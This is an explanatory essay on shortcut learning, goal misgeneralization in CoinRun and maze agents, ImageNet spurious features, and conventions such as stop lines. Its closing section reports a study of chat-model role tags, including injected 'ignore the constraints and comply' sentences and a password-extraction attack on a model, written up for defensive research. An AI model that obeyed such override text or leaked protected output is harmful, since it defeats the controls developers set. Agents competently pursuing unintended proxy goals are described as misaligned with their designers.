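# When a Spurious-Looking Cue Is Part of the Intended Goal

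## What does a shortcut test assume about the designer's goal?

In shortcut learning, a machine learning system solves its training task using a rule that its designers did not intend and that fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate, having learned little about the disease.

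A shortcut test checks whether a system relies on an incidental feature instead of what its designers wanted it to track. The test therefore assumes that the designers did not want the system to use that feature. This is a safe assumption for a metal token in a chest X-ray, which is clearly incidental to pneumonia, but it is less safe for other features. A painted line on a floor may be what marks the place to stop, and a required format may be part of the task even if it looks decorative. If the designers wanted the system to use such a feature, a tester who marks the system down for using it is penalizing correct behavior.

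### The basic terms

A cue is any feature of the input or surroundings that a system can use to decide what to do. The X-rays contained at least two cues, the state of the lungs and the token. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to achieve, including in situations that were not in the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets later, such as the move to new hospitals. In statistics, a spurious correlation is an association that is not causal, but machine learning researchers often use the phrase for any association the designers do not want the system to use. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data by using a cue the designers did not intend, and fails when that cue is no longer correlated with the goal.

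Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, set out the causal side of this with an example much like the X-rays. A research centre trains a classifier to read diagnoses off patients' written records. The records come from several hospitals, which differ both in how common the illness is and in how the staff write. At new hospitals accuracy falls, and a later look at the classifier shows it giving heavy weight to formatting markers. A small causal diagram lays the situation out:

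```
diagnosis  --->  written record  --->  prediction
hospital   --->  written record
diagnosis  <...>  hospital
```

An arrow in such a diagram runs from a possible cause to its effect, and a missing arrow rules out that influence. The dotted link means only that two things occur together, here perhaps because a specialist clinic sees more cases of the illness. The clinic also has its own boilerplate, so boilerplate predicts illness even though neither causes the other. The hospital is a confounder, a factor that makes two other things vary together.

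An intervention sets one element of the diagram by hand and leaves the rest alone. Here a tester would keep the patient's true condition and rewrite the record as a different hospital would have written it, producing a counterfactual record. If X(z) is the record as hospital z would write it, then a classifier f whose output does not depend on house style satisfies f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of hospitals z and z′.

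### How the test works

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of a shortcut test by training a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller and had fewer white pixels. The network could therefore tell the two apart by shape, location, or number of white pixels. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but that result could not show which rule it had learned, because all of these rules give the same answers on such pictures.

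The experimenters then broke the agreement between shape and location by moving the shapes around. The network's accuracy fell to chance, as it would under a pure location rule. If shapes appear in all four corners equally often, half of them are where training would have put them, and the rule gets those right. The other half are conflict cases, test cases in which two cues that agreed in training call for different behaviour. For example, a star in the top left corner is a star by shape but a moon by location. The test counts "star" as the correct answer, so a network that follows location is marked wrong.

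The tester decides which answers count as correct. If the designers had wanted to detect position and had chosen stars and moons arbitrarily, the same network, with the same outputs, would score perfectly, and a network that went by shape would drop to chance. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people often have clear expectations. They also point out that a network cannot infer from this training data which rule was intended, and that designers do not always want a task done the way humans do it. In medicine, for example, they may want something better. How people usually classify a picture of a star is good evidence of what the designers intended, but it does not define their goal.

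The definition of a shortcut also depends on the designer's goal. A shortcut fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, while the intended rule succeeds. But any rule fails on some test set if the labels are chosen to contradict it. The location rule fails because somebody labelled the moved stars by shape.

Feder and colleagues state the assumption in their definition of an invariance test. The tester changes a property of the input that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the correct label, and checks that the prediction stays the same. They pair it with the sensitivity test, in which the tester makes the smallest change that should flip the label and checks that the prediction flips too. Both tests require a person to say what the correct label is after the change. For hospital boilerplate, the analyst's belief is safe enough, because template text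 doesn't cause illness.

The assumption about the designer's goal quickly becomes less safe, sometimes before any scoring starts. Feder and colleagues consider turning an American text into a British one while leaving everything else alone. "Colors" plainly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the text's subject counts as part of its locale or as part of the content the tester meant to hold fixed. Two careful annotators could produce different counterfactuals and so reach different verdicts on the same model.

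### CoinRun

The same kind of test exists for agents, systems that act in an environment and learn from reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and monsters and other obstacles lie between them. Hitting an obstacle ends the level.

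In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) turned the game into a shortcut test. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random accessible places. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

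This is called goal misgeneralization. After a distribution shift, a system competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the feedback in training was correct. Langosco and colleagues define it in terms of reward. The agent earns little reward in the new environment because it keeps acting capably but appears to optimise a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that covers systems trained without reward. The model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. This definition does not require the model to have an inner representation of a goal or a desire to pursue one.

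A raw count of coins collected is a misleading measure of how thoroughly the agents ignored the coin, because an agent running right will often bump into it on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude baseline that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. They think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck plausibly explains the small gap. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agents' scores hardly changed, averaged over ten training runs and 1,000 episodes. A level with a moved coin is therefore not automatically a conflict case, because if the coin lies on the path to the end, both goals lead to much the same run.

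"The end of the level" is itself a loose description of what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one the character could pass through, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Its behaviour therefore fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". Yet the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The agent had learned two unintended proxies, and neither was quite what an observer would have described after watching it play.

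When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, results on the moved-coin test improved greatly, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level, and those agents found the coin anywhere in it. The share of altered levels needed varies with the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. For agents to learn to pursue the cheese, standard training had to separate it from the rival cue in about 1% of levels when that cue was a dish and about 10% when it was a corner of the maze.

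The added 2% of levels do more than make the training data more diverse. They reward the agent for getting the coin in places where reaching the end is not rewarded, which no number of ordinary levels could do. The experimenters had already decided that the coin was the goal, and they used these levels to train the agent toward it. Had they moved the coin and rewarded reaching the end instead, the same method would presumably have produced agents that run past coins, which would then have been the correct behavior.

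Abdel Sadek and colleagues go further and automate the search for conflict cases. Their method trains the agent on levels chosen for high regret, meaning the gap between the best return anyone could get in level θ and the return that the agent's policy π gets there:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

An agent that heads for the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is elsewhere, so such levels become more common in its training. In the corner maze, this prevented misgeneralization even when conflict levels made up only 1% of the underlying supply, where standard training still failed. The designer has to know the goal, because V is the return under the true goal, but doesn't have to know in advance which cue will tempt the agent. The paper assumes a reliable reward for that goal in the conflict levels and leaves to future work the case where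 the goal is underspecified there.

### Why the coin?

During the original training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so why does running to the end count as the error?

Langosco and colleagues define the intended objective as the reward the agent trained on, which is computed by code that checks for coins. That code gives a value for every possible level, including levels not yet generated, so it determines what an agent earns after the coin moves. Cobbe and colleagues had made the coin the only source of reward years before anyone ran the moved-coin test, so the testers did not pick the goal after seeing the behaviour. CoinRun is also a research toy, and nobody needs the coins, so there is little further purpose that the reward could fail to capture.

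A shortcut test leaves open what the agent could have known. Armstrong and colleagues describe two candidate rewards, 1 for first reaching the coin and 1 for first reaching the right-hand end, and observe that they are the same on the training levels. The agent would therefore have received the same feedback whichever one the designers intended. Cobbe and colleagues describe the goal as collecting the single coin "that lies at the end of the level", which gives the agent's critics less support than one might expect. Read naturally, the last words only describe the coin's location, but they put both cues into one description, and once the coin has moved, nothing in the level fits all of it.

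Armstrong and colleagues' remedy shows that the missing information was a person's preference between two possible goals. Their algorithm, a proprietary one from the company Aligned AI, used unrewarded test levels to produce both reward hypotheses. A person then looked at two images, one showing success under each hypothesis, and picked the coin. With that one bit of information, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A cautious version that didn't receive it and tried to satisfy both hypotheses got the coin in 65.42%.

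The larger gap concerns systems that have no such code. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, from the design objective, which they actually used to build the system. In CoinRun the two can look the same. When the design objective comes from human ratings or hand-made labels, it may cover only the cases that somebody rated or labelled. Richard Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, makes the related point that calling a failure goal misgeneralization requires evaluating the original reward in the new environment. That makes sense when the two environments are similar. After a large shift, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human evaluators, which makes a wrongly specified reward hard to distinguish from a wrongly generalised goal. Langosco and colleagues are similarly cautious about a maze experiment in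 which the agent must choose between colour and shape, calling the result misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to go by shape.

### A warehouse robot

An invented example helps distinguish the possibilities. A company trains a robot to carry pallets through a warehouse and stop at loading bays. Every bay in the training warehouse has a dock door and a yellow floor marking in front of it, and neither appears anywhere else. Operators approve each stop at a bay and mark down each stop elsewhere. The robot learns to stop at every bay and nowhere else.

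Then the company opens a second warehouse. Some of its dock doors have no marking, and some yellow markings lie in the middle of an aisle, far from any door. What should the robot do? A reading is one precise statement of what the intended goal could be, which says what is correct in every conflict case. Three of them fit the training equally well:

| What the robot meets | Stop at doors | Stop at markings | Stop only where both are present |
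|---|---|---|---|
| Door and marking | stop | stop | stop |
| Door, no marking | stop | drive on | drive on |
| Marking, no door | drive on | stop | drive on |
| Neither | drive on | drive on | drive on |

Each reading is plausible. Pallets leave through doors, so a designer may regard the paint as only an aid to human drivers. A safety manager may have painted the markings to fix where vehicles are allowed to stand. Or a bay may be open for use only when it has both a door and a marking. (Stopping wherever either one appears would also fit the training, but the example omits that rule for simplicity.) The operators' approvals don't show which reading is right, because every approved stop had a door and a marking. Unlike in CoinRun, there is no code to consult, only people who said "loading bay" and never had to define the term.

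Suppose a tester sends the robot past one unmarked door and one marking without a door, and the robot stops only at the marking. If the company wanted it to stop at doors, the robot has failed both conflict cases and looks like a textbook shortcut learner. If the company wanted it to stop at markings, the robot has passed both. If the company wanted it to stop only at marked doors, the robot was right to pass the door and wrong to stop at the marking.

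## By what standard is a cue called spurious?

A tester who calls the robot's floor marking spurious could mean several things. In the statistical sense, the word means that a correlation is not causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with the moon. Its phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two vary together, although changing the tide would not brighten the sky. Someone could still predict the tides fairly well from a light meter.

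Machine learning researchers often mean something else by "spurious". The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins with the statistical meaning, but its formal definition requires the spurious feature to be "non-predictive" of the label, which would exclude the light meter. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioner's face. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), describes Clever Hans behaviour as the use of "unintended cues", a definition that depends on what somebody intended.

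### Four standards in published research

Bell and Wang wanted to know how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious. Their search found 713 papers. They drew 200 at random, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. After a close reading of these 65, they applied the resulting categories to the other 513 papers, which added 222 and brought the total to 287. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. Far more appealed to one or more of four other standards:

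| Standard | A model should use only correlations that | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on data it has not seen | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a human would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

Bell and Wang criticise all four. Researchers who appeal to relevance do not define it, and in image classification they commonly assume that the foreground object matters and the background does not. One photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, shows a person proudly holding up a tench, a freshwater fish. The 1,000 labels include "tench" but neither "angler" nor "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, though the photographer may have considered the person relevant too.

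Generalizability is a problematic standard because no correlation holds everywhere, and researchers rarely specify which new data they mean. A "natural" change could mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation might hold for one but not the other. Causal invariance is a formal attempt to narrow the range. Even at a single new hospital, a model can do well on average but fail for many patients. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that MIT researchers found models that were among the best at one hospital but the worst for up to 75% of patients at a second, where a high average hid the failure.

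A tester who uses human-likeness as the standard needs a stable account of how people do the task. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research draws its participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that some findings about visual perception changed substantially when researchers repeated the studies elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a model only needs to give the same answers as a person or must also reach them in the same way.

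A real correlation can still be called spurious if relying on it causes harm. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so mentioning one is some evidence that a message is abusive, but a filter that relies on this evidence will also flag innocent messages about the group. Some researchers object to any use of a sensitive attribute such as gender, even if it does little harm, so the tester has to decide which harms count.

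The survey covers what researchers write in their papers, and many papers use these standards to motivate their work without stating a definition. It does not show how often researchers would disagree about a particular cue. The four standards agree on many familiar examples, which may be why researchers have managed without choosing between them.

### The X-ray token

The metal token in the pneumonia scans is one of these familiar examples. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and also tested them on scans from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random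 scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Sorting scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled scans from the two training hospitals. A network trained on scans from both hospitals reached 0.931 on those pooled scans but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The network had learned something about the disease, since it scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

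Zech and colleagues saw the token highlighted in a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital. Retellings of the study often mistakenly say that the pneumonia network used the token. The hospital network did not need the token, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Another experiment gives better evidence that pneumonia networks use the hospital as a cue. The researchers varied the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, while holding the overall rate at 5%. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled scans and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled scans and 0.641 on the Indiana scans. Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia, so its scores are rough, but a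 gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Bell and Wang ask what is wrong with a model that uses the token. The problem could be that the token has nothing to do with pneumonia, that the model will fail at new hospitals, that no physician would diagnose this way, or that patients could be harmed. All four complaints are fair, but they depend on different facts. If the model only scored scans from the same two hospitals, and their pneumonia rates never changed, the complaint about new hospitals would no longer apply, but the token would still have nothing to do with pneumonia.

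Chest tubes show the difference between the standards more clearly. Doctors use them to treat a collapsed lung, so many scans that show the condition also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. They add that such cues, which reflect common medical practice, may generalize well and still have little clinical use. In an emergency department, a patient with an untreated collapsed lung has no tube yet, so the network could miss the person who needs help. Human-likeness doesn't clearly rule out the tube, because a radiologist who saw one might well draw the same inference. Missing untreated patients is a failure to generalize, but a tester who only compared hospitals would not have found it.

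### Part of the object or only near it

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines relevance in a measurable way. A core feature is always part of the object's definition, while a spurious feature is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it, such as the fingers that often appear in photographs of sticking plasters.

Researchers took 232 ImageNet classes and, for each, the five artificial neurons that contributed most to a network's prediction of that class. Crowd workers looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. Five workers per neuron decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, they judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious.

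Singla and Feizi then added visual noise to one region at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. One network recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered that accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

In the first version of the study, workers were told to call a feature spurious if removing it would not change the label. They called limbs spurious for "dog" because a dog is still recognisable without them. Under the final wording, limbs are core, so their classification depended on how the definition was worded.

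There is also a formal version, which Singla and Feizi themselves call incomplete. If L is the label, C the core features and S the spurious ones, then

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C).

Once the core features C are known, the spurious features S add no information about the label. But S can still be informative when C is hidden, as it often is in photographs.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found cases of this kind. In one picture, most of a matchstick lies outside the frame, and the network labels it correctly because it detects the flame. The flame is spurious by the definition but is good evidence of a match. In another picture, the network labels a fireboat an airship because of what looks like a cloudy sky. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the label. One neuron, which probably responds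 to mountains, is spurious for "ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano".

Singla and colleagues examined how often spurious features help. For each of the 324 classes with both core and spurious features, they compared the images that a network correctly assigned to the class with those it wrongly assigned there. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious features more and the core features less, which suggests that the spurious features caused the mistakes. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped to identify the true members. The remaining 223 classes showed neither pattern.

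This comparison covers one network and doesn't alter the images, so it is only suggestive about causes. In another of their experiments, training networks to rely less on everything outside the core regions did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images (it went from 74.37% to 74.95%). This suggests that features outside those regions help only a little on average, or that networks can do without them. Still, for a class like "matchstick", a tester who penalised every use of a feature outside the object would penalise some sound inferences.

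### The bird feeder

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, judge a cue by how the classifier uses it. They note that even humans use context to become more confident, so doing the same is not necessarily a flaw in a classifier. They call a spurious feature harmful when it is enough to make the classifier predict an object that is not in the image.

Their main example is the hummingbird. About 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The researchers collected real photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them, and four classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss this error, because feeders in the ImageNet training data always appear with a hummingbird.

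The classifiers labeled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird" even though "bee" is one of their 1,000 labels, so the lack of a "bird feeder" label doesn't fully explain the errors. A larger version of ImageNet does have a label for bird feeders, and classifiers trained on it first were less prone to errors of this kind but still made many.

Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 harmful features in 233 classes by this stricter standard, while Singla and colleagues had found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. The totals are only loosely comparable because the two teams used different networks and feature-extraction methods. The earlier method had missed the bird feeder.

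The behavioural standard allows a model to use the flame as evidence of a match, provided that it doesn't label a flame alone "matchstick". The tester doesn't have to decide what is part of an object, but someone still has to decide whether the object is present. Two people checked each photograph in the resulting test set to confirm that the object was absent, which is easy to judge for hummingbirds.

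### The floor marking

The loading bay is a harder case. Suppose first that the company wants the robot to stop at dock doors, and that the robot stops at yellow markings. The company knows every warehouse the robot will ever work in, and together they contain 1,000 of these markings. Of these, 990 are in front of doors, every door has one, and the other ten are left over in aisles.

The marking is spurious by the standard of relevance, since paint is not part of a door. It is a good cue by generalizability, because it is right 99% of the time across the whole range of use, and it is acceptable by human-likeness, because human drivers look for the paint too. Harmfulness depends on the ten stray markings. If one lies in front of a fire exit, a parked robot could block people's escape, and a company might reasonably refuse to accept that however rarely it happened. The marking is harmful in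 any case by the behavioural standard of Neuhaus and colleagues, because the paint alone is enough to make the robot stop, even in an empty aisle where nobody minds.

If the markings instead define where vehicles may stand, the paint is fully relevant. The result of the behavioural test also changes, because a marking without a door is then a place to stop, so the tester can no longer count it as a case in which the object is missing.

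### Is spuriousness in the eye of the beholder?

Bell and Wang conclude that what makes a correlation spurious is rarely a property of the data itself. This claim is well supported. The mountain neuron is spurious for one label and core for another, and studying the pixels alone would not reveal for which label it is spurious.

Whether a correlation is causal does not depend on what a researcher wants, so the first claim goes too far if it means that one person's verdict is as good as another's. The metal token does not cause pneumonia, and removing it would not cure the disease. Researchers may still be unsure whether a correlation is causal, because training data usually do not show what would happen if somebody changed one thing.

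The other standards do depend on a purpose, but people can state a purpose and then check a cue against it. If the goal is to detect pneumonia at hospitals that supplied no training scans, the hospital's signature is a bad cue, and anyone can inspect the evidence for this, which is the gap between 0.899 and 0.641. If the goal is instead to rank all the scans from the two original hospitals in a single list by the probability of pneumonia, the hospital is strong evidence, enough for 0.861 by itself. Few doctors would use such a list, since they need to tell their own patients apart, but even someone who finds the goal pointless can see that the cue serves it.

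Deciding whether a cue is spurious still takes some judgment after the goal and the range of use are fixed. "Part of the object" can have more than one defensible meaning, as the example of the dog's limbs shows. In the warehouse, the company can count the stray markings and measure how long the robot blocks each aisle, but it still has to decide how much blocking to accept.

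## When does a convention become part of the goal?

People treat many cues as binding even though designers chose them more or less freely. The floor marking in a loading bay looks incidental because the bay would work about as well if the marking were blue instead of yellow, or half a metre further from the wall. A road crew could likewise have painted a stop line two metres further on, but a driver who stops there has still stopped in the wrong place.

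A cue like the stop line is constitutive, meaning that it makes something count as the goal, whereas other paint only tends to be near the goal. The two can look identical, so telling them apart requires some explanation of how an arbitrary mark comes to obligate people.

### Arbitrary but binding

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view. Lewis starts from coordination problems, situations in which people can coordinate in more than one way and do well only if their choices fit together. Two drivers who meet on a road face one. If passing safely is worth 1 to each of them and a collision is worth 0, the payoffs are:

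| | Second driver keeps right | Second driver keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First driver keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither side of the road is better in itself, but once everybody else keeps right, each driver has a strong reason to keep right too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's full definition. A regularity R in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if the following is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on:

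1. All members of the group follow R.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it.
3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Each member wants the whole group to follow R, as long as no more than one person fails to.
5. Each member would want the whole group to follow some other regularity R′, incompatible with R, as long as no more than one person failed to follow R′.

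The convention is arbitrary because an alternative, R′, exists, but it is binding because nobody gains by departing from it alone. Nothing about roads makes the right-hand side correct in the United States, yet a self-driving car that treated keeping right as an accident of its training data would soon crash.

Some conventions rest on a cue that is random by design. The encyclopedia describes two people who want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. Eating together is worth 2 to the one who gets their favourite and 1 to the other, and eating apart is worth nothing. If they randomise separately, the best they can do in equilibrium is 2/3 each on average, because they often end up in different places. If they both watch one coin toss and use it to choose the restaurant, they average 3/2 each. The solution is to follow the coin, even though it has nothing to do with food. Some philosophers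 treat conventions in general as following a shared signal in this way, as drivers do when they watch the same traffic light.

Lewis's account fits a stop line only roughly, because the line's position is not fully arbitrary. A road crew could paint it a little nearer or further away, but not in the middle of the junction. Several philosophers therefore treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. *Convention for One Thought* argues that a single person can have a convention, which coordinates that person's past and future selves. For example, someone who runs a warehouse alone might paint a stripe as a reminder of where to park.

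A more serious objection, from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert and others, is that conventions concern how people should behave as well as how they do. Gilbert gives the example of a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though hardly anyone still sends them. Lewis's definition excludes this convention because too few people conform. Lewis did argue that conventions tend to become norms, since other people expect and prefer conformity. Gilbert replies that a tendency is not enough, because a group could in theory have a convention in Lewis's sense without anyone regarding it as a norm.

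This means that a robot's designers can't tell whether a behavior is required by counting how often it occurs. Every vehicle might stop on the paint even though nobody cares whether it does, or half the drivers might ignore paint that sets where they must stop.

### What counts as the stopping place

Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, addresses the requirement more directly by distinguishing constitutive rules from regulative ones. Constitutive rules create the activity they regulate, and their general form is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, moving a knight to a certain square counts as putting the king in check, and check does not exist outside the rules of chess. Regulative rules govern something people could do anyway. A speed limit is regulative because people could drive fast or slowly before there were limits.

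Searle also distinguishes objects by how they perform their function. A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure, while a banknote pays for things only because people collectively accept it as money. A concrete block at the end of a loading bay is like the knife, since it will stop a robot whatever anyone thinks. A painted line is like the banknote. Smit and Buekens (2023) illustrate Searle's formula with a specific line that counts as the goal line during a game of football.

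Stop lines involve both sorts of rule. "Stop before you enter the junction" is regulative, because driving and stopping exist without it. "This stripe counts as the place to stop" is constitutive, because without some such rule the stripe is only paint. A tester needs to know whether the stripe fixes the correct answer. Critics of Searle's distinction point out that every rule trivially creates some new behaviour, if only obeying it, which may be right about rules in general but doesn't matter much for this purpose.

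Traffic law shows how much a convention's place in the goal can depend on a decision. Under the New York State Senate's *Stop signs and yield signs* (2014), a driver at a stop sign must stop at a clearly marked stop line. If there is no line, the driver must stop before the crosswalk, and if there is no crosswalk either, at the point nearest the other road that gives a view of approaching traffic. The New Hampshire General Court's *Stop Signs; Yield Signs* requires the driver to stop before the crosswalk, or at the stop line if there is no crosswalk.

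Suppose a junction has a stop line a few metres before its crosswalk, and a driver crosses the line and stops just short of the crosswalk. This breaks New York's rule but not New Hampshire's. The paint, the car and the danger to pedestrians could be the same in both states, so studying the junction alone wouldn't show whether the driver stopped in the right place. Both states presumably want drivers to see the traffic before they pull out, and both use the driver's view to decide the stopping point only as a last resort. But at a New York junction with a stop line, a driver can't justify stopping beyond it by saying the view was better there.

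### If someone moved the marking

These examples suggest a test. If someone with the authority to move the marking moved it, and everything else stayed the same, would the right action change too? In New York, if the highway department repaints a stop line three metres further back, drivers must stop three metres further back.

Suppose the painters at a warehouse always put a yellow stripe in front of each dock door because their instructions happen to include one. The company wants pallets at the doors and doesn't care about the stripes. If the manager has a stripe repainted three metres to the left, the pallets still belong at the door, because the stripe was at most a proxy for the door's location.

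Authority is an essential part of the test:

| Who moves the marking | The marking defines the stopping place | The marking is only usually near it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority | The right place moves | The right place stays |
| Someone without authority | The right place stays | The right place stays |

New York law makes the same distinction. Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 153* defines traffic control devices, including markings, as those placed by authority of a public body or official with jurisdiction, so a white stripe painted by a prankster is not a stop line. Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1115* forbids anyone to alter or remove traffic control devices without lawful authority.

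A driver usually can't tell who painted a line. New York law therefore presumes that an authority placed any traffic device that is in roughly the proper position, unless competent evidence shows otherwise. So a driver who stops at the prankster's line has made a reasonable mistake. For a robot, too, it helps to separate where the right place is from what the robot could have known, because its camera shows the same yellow stripe whether a safety manager or a vandal painted it.

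A tester who moves a marking to see whether the robot follows has to specify whether the tester is acting for the company or as a vandal, because the robot's behaviour will be the same in both cases. If the marking defines the bay and the tester acts for the company, moving it may have created a new bay, and a robot that stops there is correct. If the tester is acting as a vandal, the bay is still where it was, and a robot that stops at the moved marking is in the wrong place.

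The test also distinguishes a goal that changes when the cue moves from a goal that follows the cue. Suppose a bay is open only where a door and a marking occur together, which was one of the three readings of the robot's goal. If the manager moves the marking away from the door, the robot should no longer stop at the old place, but it should not stop at the new one either, because the marking is only part of what defines a bay. The test works only if the manager changes nothing else. If the manager moves the marking because the door is moving too, the result doesn't show whether the marking matters.

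A habit that fails the test now can pass it later, without anyone announcing the change. Suppose forklift drivers notice that the robots always stop on the stripes, and start cutting across the space behind them. A robot that stops at the door but a metre behind its stripe is now in a driver's way. Drivers expect the stripe to mark the edge of the robot's space, and prefer that every vehicle respect it. The habit now meets most of Lewis's conditions, although it began with a painter's instructions. The company may still care only about doors, but a good stop is now better described as "at the door and on the stripe".

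### Role tags in language models

A chat model receives one long string of text, in which the developer's instructions (the system prompt) come before the user's message. Special markers, called role tags, show where each part begins and ends. The choice of markers is arbitrary, but they are supposed to determine whether the model treats text as the developer's or the user's. If the developer's software moves a sentence from the user's part into the system's part, the model should treat it as the developer's. If a user types an imitation of the tags, the model should still treat the text as the user's, since the user has no authority over the tags.

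Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the tags in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They used 50 cases in which the system prompt contained instructions to refuse certain requests and the user made one of those requests. To each case they added a sentence instructing the model to ignore the constraints and comply, either in the user message or at the end of the system prompt. Ordinary GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. A version fine-tuned to prioritize system instructions over user instructions refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively.

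The tag made almost no difference to the fine-tuned model, even though the model looks safer. It had apparently learned to distrust a type of sentence, whoever wrote it. Training meant to sharpen the distinction between the roles had nearly erased it. That would still need explaining even if refusal is arguably the better answer to a system prompt that contradicts itself.

For the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples with 50 different system instructions. Each user message could be read either as material for the system's task or as a separate instruction. For example, the system prompt might ask whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message might be "What if humans could live forever?" The right output was "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question. Because the training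 data contained no attacks, the model couldn't do well by memorising what attacks look like.

The researchers then attacked the model. In one case, the system prompt told it to check the user's text for a password and reply only "Access Granted" or "Access Denied". The user, without the password, asked for a grammar check of the sentence "Access Granted", to be repeated if correct, and the model repeated it. Grammar checking resembled tasks that had appeared as system instructions in training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two parts in their validation data, the outputs stayed largely the same, so the model was going by the type of task. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with the right answers to match, helped a great deal:

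| Attacks resisted | TensorTrust Hijacking | TensorTrust Extraction | Gandalf Ignore | Gandalf Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4% | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| First training set | 33% | 33% | 86% | 90% |
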